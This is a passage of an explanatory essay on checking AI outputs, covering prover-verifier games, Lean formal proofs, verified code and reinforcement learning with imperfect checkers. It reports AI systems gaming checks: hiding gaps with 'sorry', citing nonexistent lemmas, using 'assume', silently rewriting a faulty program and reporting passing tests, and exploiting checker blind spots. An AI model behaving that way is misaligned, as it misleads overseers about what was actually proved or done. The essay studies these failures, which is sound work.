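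There were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but came eleventh out of twelve for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy, at 70%, and first for helpfulness, so high accuracy doesn't rule out helpful reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues also find that a model's helpfulness score gives some indication of how well weak models can verify its reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less of one on factual questions. The study does not replicate the game, because nobody trained these models to satisfy a checker and the main measure uses only reasoning that reached the right answer.

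### Leaving the solver alone

If the tax comes from making one text do two jobs, a second model could do the explaining. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this themselves, partly because pressure on a model's working might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each of its solutions, and the game takes place between the translator and a checker:

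- The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer and present it convincingly.
- The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.
- The checker learns to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones.

They tested the result on 1,024 grade-school problems and compared it with their own version of the ordinary game.

| System | Right answers |
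|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver's score with and without the translator differs by one question. This small difference is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A model that wrote any text and then copied the answer would score just as well. Writing text that supports the answer is harder, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the translations. They observe only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

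A shorter solution is not always easier to check. In one printed example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 works out 42 and then 126, then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition that produces it. The sneaky translation from the same round also works out 42 and 126, but gives the answer as 126. Since the working is practically the same in both, someone who reads only the working might well prefer the wrong answer, which at least matches the last line.

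The training reward may also encourage persuasive translations of wrong answers. Kim and Lee score four translations at a time and rescale the scores, so the highest is at most about 1.7 above the average. When the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score gets a reward of minus its rescaled score, which is about −1.7 at worst, while one with a below-average score gets −2. The formula therefore penalizes an unconvincing translation of a wrong answer more than a fairly convincing one.

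Here, the ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the gain from training for correctness (12.7 of 47.4 points), while OpenAI's prover kept half. Kim and Lee had changed OpenAI's setup by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer, using different training methods for both players, and stopping after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B as the checker.

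The most important difference may be that the translator starts from the solver's working, which can run to 2,048 tokens, while the prover in the ordinary game had to write its finished solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason in private before it writes for the checker. Without that comparison, the table shows that a translator can preserve a solver's accuracy, but not how much of the ordinary game's loss comes from combining solving with writing for the checker.

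### When there is no short justification

A grade-school problem can always be justified in a few lines of arithmetic, but other correct answers may have no short justification. A solver might correctly conclude that a large 3-SAT instance has no solution when the only available justification is the record of an enormous search. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot justify in words.

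A translator can keep the solver's answer in such cases, but it cannot get a sound checker to accept that answer. Suppose a solver is right on 57% of questions, and a third of those right answers have no justification that the checker can follow. The translator's accuracy is still 57%, but the checker accepts right answers to at most 38% of the questions. The loss is in coverage (the share of questions for which users get an answer they can rely on) rather than accuracy. Kim and Lee's table would not show this loss, because it counts right answers whether or not the checker accepts them.

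The main experiment of *Trust but Verify*, which used models not trained in the game, gives an idea of the loss in coverage. Haiku accepted Sonnet's unrevised answers to 77% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 points lower, or roughly 54%, so the system withheld a right answer to about one question in eight.

Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium the translator is faithful and the checker is complete and sound. But their proof assumes that a perfect checker is available, and it counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right. Such a checker would have to contain the answers already, so it would not need a translation. The theorem would also hold under a weaker assumption, that every right answer has some justification that the checker can recognise and that cannot be imitated for a wrong answer.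 It is unclear whether such justifications exist for hard problems.

So when a claim has no short justification, a translator that has to write a single text probably can't remove the loss in accuracy. But some claims become checkable when the checker can ask questions. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs differ by more than the labels on their nodes. There may be no short written proof of this, but the checker can use the method from the earlier example about squares. It secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the labels, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the claim is false, the prover can only guess.

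### Letting the checker ask questions

Kirchner and colleagues use the same one-message format as Anil and colleagues. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day extend the game to several messages. They object that Anil and colleagues' theorem covers only protocols in which the checker never accepts a false claim. With that restriction, the game can handle only problems in NP, probably far fewer than interactive proofs can.

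Simply allowing errors in the one-message game does not work. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a small example with four possible inputs in which a valid protocol exists but is not an equilibrium, because the prover gets a higher payoff by sending a different message. The game's equilibrium is not a valid protocol.

One weakness of the original game is that it averages losses over the inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a false claim of some rare kind, and the checker gives "yes" a 90% probability on all of these. This adds only about 0.002 to its average loss, although the checker is badly unsound. Zero average loss would rule out such mistakes, but it requires that a perfect checker be available. Otherwise, training may allow rare failures in exchange for small gains elsewhere.

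Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score the players by their worst cases. Let e₁ be the checker's highest error rate on any true claim and e₀ its highest error rate on any false one. The checker tries to minimise e₁ + e₀, and the prover tries to minimise e₁ − e₀. They prove that if a valid proof system exists, the approximate equilibria in which the checker commits to its strategy first are exactly the valid proof systems. The worst case is hard to find among inputs that nobody has sampled. They suggest adding a third network that searches for hard inputs, but their experiments do not use one.

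In their first experiment, the checker must decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes are the same apart from their labels. It is too limited to do this reliably alone, but it learned to answer almost perfectly when it could exchange several messages with a prover. One simple strategy is to pick a node in one graph and have the prover identify its counterpart in the other. When the prover could send only one message, the checker did no better than it did alone. In principle, one message listing every matching pair of nodes could prove that two graphs are the same, so the result reflects what these networks learned more than a limit on one-message proofs.

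The second experiment was closer to practical work. The checker, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program did what a plain-language description asked. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and both sides trained for eight rounds. Checkers that could question one prover, or two provers unable to talk to each other, were about 11% more accurate than a checker trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each case ten times and counted the cases that the checker got wrong every time. Checkers with two provers had the fewest such cases, perhaps because they could compare the provers' answers.

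Part of the 11% probably comes from how the lone checker learned. It trained only on runs in which it had guessed right, and because it began by rejecting most programs, this made it even less likely to accept one. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some guesses with the true answer during training, the lone checker became much more accurate, while the accuracy of the checkers that could ask questions changed little on average. The same correction reduced the number of programs that the checker misjudged every time, whether or not it could question a prover.

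## Machine-checked proofs of theorems and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day trained their checkers because writing a formal specification for each program was impractical. When someone has written a specification, a proof assistant can do the checking. Unlike the checker for greatest common divisors, a proof assistant can check any argument written in its language, whether about prime numbers or a program that sorts a list. Nobody therefore has to prove a new checker sound for each task.

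### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof assistant that appears most often in recent AI work, needs a formal statement and a proof. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal version is roughly: for all natural numbers a and b, if a = 2k and b = 2m for some k and m, then there is an r with a + b = 2r. A person or an AI system proves it with commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what is left to prove:

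1. At the start, the goal is to find an r with 2k + 2m = 2r.
2. The command "use k + m" supplies r, and the goal becomes 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. A tactic for algebra proves this equation, and no goals remain.

Some tactics are large programs and may contain bugs. These bugs don't endanger the result, because every tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, and the kernel checks each step by the same rules, however long the proof is. The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's had one in 2026.

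Long proofs need more computing power to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the company asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes about Lean, to look at it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

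Lean also lets users leave gaps while they build a proof, by using the word "sorry" to close any goal without proving it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe how their AI system used "sorry" on problems it failed to solve. The system often put the whole difficulty into one lemma (an intermediate result) that restated the problem in slightly different words, and marked that lemma "sorry". It also relied on lemmas that it described as established results but that did not exist. A tired reader might miss such steps in an ordinary written proof. They are easy to catch in Lean, because a finished proof can't contain "sorry" and a program can list every unproved assumption behind it.

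### Why the statement needs a reader

Lean can establish that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false, though it looks right. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because people need to be able to write false statements, if only to disprove them. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero would fix it.

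Someone who made this mistake would probably notice it when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture was that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Inside a ball of radius r the share can be slightly higher, and the intended theorem limits it to π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for every packing. The formal version differs only in putting "there is a c" after "for every packing" instead of before it, which lets c depend on the packing. It still implies that each packing's share comes down to 74% or less as r grows, but it gives no limit at a particular radius, such as r = 100, that covers all packings.

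Checking a statement takes much more reading when it needs concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't yet define. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

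Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This evidence covers only some mistakes. A faulty definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but one that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

### What AI systems have proved

Translating an ordinary proof into formal language by hand takes about five to ten times as long as writing the original, according to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026). AI systems have greatly reduced this obstacle. Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system in which a language model edits a proof and Lean returns error messages until the proof passes. The full version also uses a specialised theorem prover and builds on the most promising earlier attempts.

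The system attempted 353 formal statements of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It settled nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A basic version with only the language model and Lean later solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest.

The number of problems this solved depends on what the statements mean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note that the nine statements belong to seven problems. Four of these are clearly resolved, two remain open because the system settled only a part or a variant, and the status of the last depends on the definition of "density". A set's density is the share of whole numbers that belong to it, but this share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher. The system disproved the conjecture for sets whose share settles at an exact value, and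 proved the version that uses upper density, the highest level that a fluctuating share keeps approaching. The version that uses the lowest such level is still open. Lean could check each proof, but a mathematician had to decide which version counted as Erdős's question.

The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A language model had translated these into Lean, so Tsoukalas and colleagues first had the system prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's opening terms. A definition of the square numbers that began 1, 4, 9 where the encyclopedia has 0, 1, 4 would fail this test. The researchers also reviewed the 44 proved statements by hand.

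In August 2026, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, had settled 147 of the same 492 formal statements with at most $50 for each. Adamczewski did not recheck the statements and thinks that some are probably wrong and that the wrong ones are likely to be easier to settle, so the number of intended conjectures settled may be somewhat lower. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

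Adamczewski and Bloom then chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. These scores could understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Theorems with published proofs are easier. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 such theorems from a leading journal, and Axiom's system had proved 40 of them in Lean by 2 October 2026.

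### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The company says its models spent an average of three hours on each result, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had none, and Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

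A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. (The 290 is a separate count from the 45% of 722, which would be about 325.) For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some formalisations were finished.

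For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Buzzard says that for many of the papers nobody has yet checked this systematically, but he has no reason to expect the checks to fail. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes measuring progress by recording which of a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems the Lean code covers. Such a record would have shown at once that the code for Lech's conjecture stopped at a corollary.

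### How much a person has to read

The reader of a formal statement can skip the proof, which is nearly all of the text. Kallel and El Louadi measured an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, of ten results with complete Lean proofs. They found 21,581,745 bytes of proofs and 56,901 bytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The amount of reading saved depends on the subject. *Lean Atlas* (2026), a tool that picks out the code that can affect a statement's meaning, cut the reading by 99% in a project on prime numbers but by only 27% in a cryptography project made up largely of definitions.

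A short statement can still be hard to check. OpenAI's ten results came with 218 custom definitions, many of them for concepts that already have standard mathematical definitions. The statement on Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, is only 223 lines long but contains 22 such custom definitions. A specialist who also reads Lean has to compare each one with its usual meaning. Kallel and El Louadi, who found that OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents, recommend using library definitions wherever these exist, even if the files get longer.

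Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that the groups in the Connes proof lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and the dispute was still going on four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi present the dispute as one that reading the statement cannot settle, but they also report that the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and the critic was wrong on that point. A reader would still need to check the other definitions.

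People make mistakes when they write and review formal statements. Human experts had formalised and reviewed all 50 statements in the *Annals* dataset, but two AI models then audited them and found errors in 11. By October 2026, Formal Conjectures, the open collection that supplied the Erdős statements, held 3,604 statements and had needed 511 fixes for such errors.

As with AI critics of code, a person can confirm an error that an AI auditor reports, but the auditor's approval is weaker evidence. *M2F* (2026), a system that formalises textbooks, uses AI reviewers only to sort statements for human attention, because the reviewers may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements.

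Meta's experience supports this caution. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who soon found serious faults. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through those formalisations judged none of them accurate.

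Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool could take over this job completely. A program can compare two formal statements, but the question in a mathematician's head isn't formal, and someone has to judge whether any formal version of it is faithful. This seems right, but tools can still reduce the risk. Trying small values, including zero, would have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two people could also formalise the same question separately and have Lean check a proof that their versions are equivalent. They might still share a misunderstanding, but a slip by one of them would probably show up.

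### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formal statement is faithful, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

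They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version is weaker because it requires m + 5. The theorem is unaffected because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. But anyone who uses the paper's stronger lemma in other work is relying on a result that the Lean code does not prove.

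Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They object to treating a Lean check as a review of the paper, and want such papers to get the same scrutiny as any other. This is a good objection, but it gives little reason to doubt the theorem itself, because a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check the formal statement, run Lean and ignore the paper.

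Proofs can also be translated from Lean into prose. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof that resolved another Erdős problem, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) later explained it in ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a translation out of Lean needs checking too. An error in the translation would make the explanation wrong but would not invalidate the theorem.

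They also claim more generally that faithful translation into Lean is harder than the halting problem. Suppose a textbook defines n as the least number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, defines r as 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation compiles with n = 0 and r = 1, and proves the formula for a number the textbook never defined. With more complicated equations, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the least n exists.

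As with Wentworth's halting example, the problem gets easier if the translator may reject hard cases. It could require a proof that n exists before using the definition, which would reject some good passages but prevent this mistake.

### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to formal program verification in 1979. As Kallel and El Louadi recount it, they argued that people come to trust a theorem because many others have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. In their view, formal verifications of programs are so long and tedious that nobody reads them, and people therefore never come to trust them in this way.

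With a proof assistant, nobody needs to read all 13 million lines, as long as there is good reason to trust the kernel, the small program that checked each of them. De Millo and his coauthors' social process can supply this trust, because everyone who uses Lean depends on the same kernel and has a reason to look for faults in it. The process is also less reliable for ordinary papers than their argument suggests. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports audits which found that the theorem in 7 of the 50 papers was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of the omissions were trivial, but the Annals is one of the most selective journals in mathematics.

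People can learn things from reading a proof that they can't learn from a certificate. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof the same day and traced its main ideas to earlier work, and one of them later added an explicit constant. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and would not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true before studying them. If knowing a theorem includes understanding why it holds, Friedman is right that a certificate is no substitute. But anyone can rerun Lean on their own computer, so its result is better grounds for belief than an expert's word.

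De Millo and his coauthors were mainly worried about programs, where the lack of readers matters less because few people want to understand the proof that a program works, as long as it does. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs about software libraries, written in the proof assistant Rocq. These proofs typically run to 600,000 lines and need essentially no manual review.

### Programs that come with proofs

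Until recently, few programs came with proofs because proofs took so much labour to write. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write them. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets the specification.

One task is to add binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the lowest digit first, so that [1, 0, 1] stands for 5 and [1, 1] for 3. The specification requires that the output equal the sum of the two inputs, and that it contain only zeros and ones if both inputs do. For 5 and 3, the correct output is [0, 0, 0, 1], or 8. The model may choose any method of addition, but its proof has to cover lists of every length.

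After each attempt, one program looks for known ways of cheating and another checks the proof. Any error messages go back to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) later tested newer models on classical algorithms in the same three languages. The results differ a great deal.

| Benchmark | Models | Dafny | Verus/Rust | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Various, 2025 | 82% | 44% | 27% |
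| *AlgoVeri* | Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri* | GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny and Verus turn a program and its specification into logical conditions for an automatic solver. The model often only has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean it has to construct more of the proof itself, which probably explains much of the difference. The lower scores on *AlgoVeri* come from harder tasks, especially advanced data structures and graph algorithms, so they don't mean that models got worse.

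On DafnyBench, an older test, models only have to restore missing hints to existing programs. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one of the models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 68%.

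Scores are much lower when the system starts from a description in ordinary language and must also write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on a set of competition problems. The best previously published result was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5, though with a different setup and budget. Stronger models have come out since, so current systems may do better on all these tests.

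### How a verified program can still be useless

Vempaty and colleagues give a specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list, but it requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, so the Dafny verifier accepts it, even though the correct answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. A proper specification would require that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Both conditions are needed, because for this list 3 would satisfy the first alone and 100 would satisfy the second alone.

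Some verified programs have no specification of their output. Vempaty and colleagues reran an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs included any condition on the output, and only 1.9% included one that referred to a separately written specification. For most of the others, Dafny had checked such things as whether the program stops, but had no general claim about its results to prove. The example in the method's standard prompt contains no condition on the output, so these figures don't measure how often models cheat. However, the 99.1% acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many of the programs work.

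Their own system ties every proof to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The most likely explanation is that some specifications missed part of the task, although faulty tests or tools could also be the cause.

One way to find weak specifications is to turn the output condition into a small program and feed it wrong answers. If the program accepts 0 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7], the specification is too weak. This method catches only the faults that the chosen examples expose. *DafnyCert* (2026) goes further and produces certificates of a specification's strength, which Dafny helps to check.

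Contradictory conditions on the input can also make a proof worthless. If a specification covers only lists that are both empty and longer than three elements, no list qualifies, so every program meets it. *DafnyCert* rejects such contradictions when Dafny detects them, but it can't rule them all out.

A model can also assume what it was supposed to prove. Verus has a command, "assume", that adds a fact without proof, because programmers sometimes need to state facts about hardware or outside libraries. A model asked to prove that its result is the largest number in the list could use this command to assume it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) warns that Verus would then report no errors. It therefore also checks that the model has not changed the task and looks for unproved assumptions in the proof.

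Some substitutions are harder for a program to spot. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalises research in economics and computation, found formal theorems that assumed claims they should have proved. A model may also verify a different program from the one people will run. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that the tests passed. The essay recommends running the original program and its formal version on the same inputs to find such differences.

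Even a sound proof of the right program covers only part of what can go wrong. The proofs in *Pre-QED* apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to the specific ways a test program calls each library. They show that the library finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. An image decoder could pass and still get every colour wrong if the test program never checks the colours.

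The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. In an attack called RowHammer, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover this. Developers can verify some of the surrounding software too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, so users no longer have to trust the solvers. They still have to trust the programs that read the input and the compilers that build the checkers. Extending the proof to the chip would require a formal description of how the chip behaves, which someone would have to check against the real chip.

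## How cheap checks raise capability, and how training exploits weak ones

A developer who has a program that checks answers can also use it to train the model that writes them. Amit and colleagues did this on a small scale with greatest common divisors. Developers of large language models do it with mathematics problems, computer programs and formal proofs, and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A typical training step goes as follows:

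1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the usual formula for the comparison. An answer with reward r gets the "advantage"

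A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The formula uses only the checker's verdict, so training makes any answer that passes more likely, whether or not it is right.

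### Verifier's law

Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls this "verifier's law" and gives five conditions:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
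- Scale: the developer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can instantly confirm that the small hexagons don't overlap and measure the large one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them, works on problems of this kind. It doesn't matter if its method works for only one problem, because people want the solution to that problem.

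"Proportional" is loose, since nobody has a unit for either quantity, but the law can still be tested as a prediction of where AI will improve fastest. Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks so far. But popular benchmarks provide little evidence about progress on tasks that are hard to check because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that failed these conditions would struggle to become popular.

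### Does progress follow checkability?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. This fits the law, but developers began using more computation per answer around the same time, so better training may not explain all of the acceleration.

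The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it too scores code automatically. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. It also allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. If Epoch is right, automatic checks make fast progress possible, but developers still have to train for the task.

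In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and gains on checkable tasks have continued in the November 2026 update, which adds much longer tasks. But models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which we would not expect from the law alone.

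Models still do worse on those tasks. Newsroom America also reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other work, or developers may have found other ways to train for it. Either way, METR's finding counts against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answers, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that cheap checks speed up progress.

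AI safety research gives another example of capability following measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods and data that would reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to prompts that get around a model's safety training. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents could try a method, check its scores and try again. The agents also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

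The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. In the TASTE study, by contrast, models did poorly when they had to choose between research proposals without a score to guide them.

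The unused benchmark and the audits make it less likely that the agents merely found ways to raise particular scores. But the results cover only failures that somebody can already measure. An agent that reduces deception on a benchmark may not have reduced the kinds that the benchmark misses.

### When half the rewards go to wrong answers

A checker that is nearly always right can still reward many wrong answers. In the earlier example, 1% of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, so in 10,000 attempts it would reward 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones.

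If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

With the same checker, about 4% of rewarded answers are wrong when the model is right on 20% of attempts, and 91% are wrong when it is right on one attempt in a thousand. The rewards are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

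Many checkers have error rates well above 1%. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, often because of formatting. A language model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

How later training affects the 99 wrong answers depends on whether the model can get them accepted again. Suppose the checker's errors are random, so any wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing each time. A wrong answer then receives an average reward of 0.01, and a right one receives 1. Training strongly favours right answers, even though half of the first rewards went to wrong ones.

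Suppose the checker has a blind spot and always accepts those 99 answers. They earn the same reward as right answers, so the reward doesn't favour the right ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes an idealised form of training in which answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they started with. Here those odds are 100 to 99, so the model would end up passing every check while being wrong about half the time.

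Random errors in the checker weaken the reward, but right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, provided the errors are not too common. If the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − f − g more than a wrong one on average. The difference is 0.6 when both error rates are 20%. When both are 50%, it is zero, and the model can learn nothing from the reward.

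In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how random errors in test results affect training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and for each group of answers they reversed every test result with a chosen probability. At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% the model reached with correct results. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

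This is reasonable evidence that moderate random noise does little harm in this setting, though the uncertainty at 20% noise allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual test results 10% of the time, the best score was 85.4%, down from 90.0% without errors, but they made only two noisy runs. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the controlled experiments did not test checkers that consistently make the same mistakes.

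Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built blind spots into a checker on purpose. Their models learned to do sums with decimals, and the checker also accepted any wrong answer that contained a chosen keyword. The result depended on what usually came with the keyword:

| Checker | Right answers after training |
|---|---|
| No blind spot | 85.6% |
| Keyword that went with ordinary working | 64.3% |
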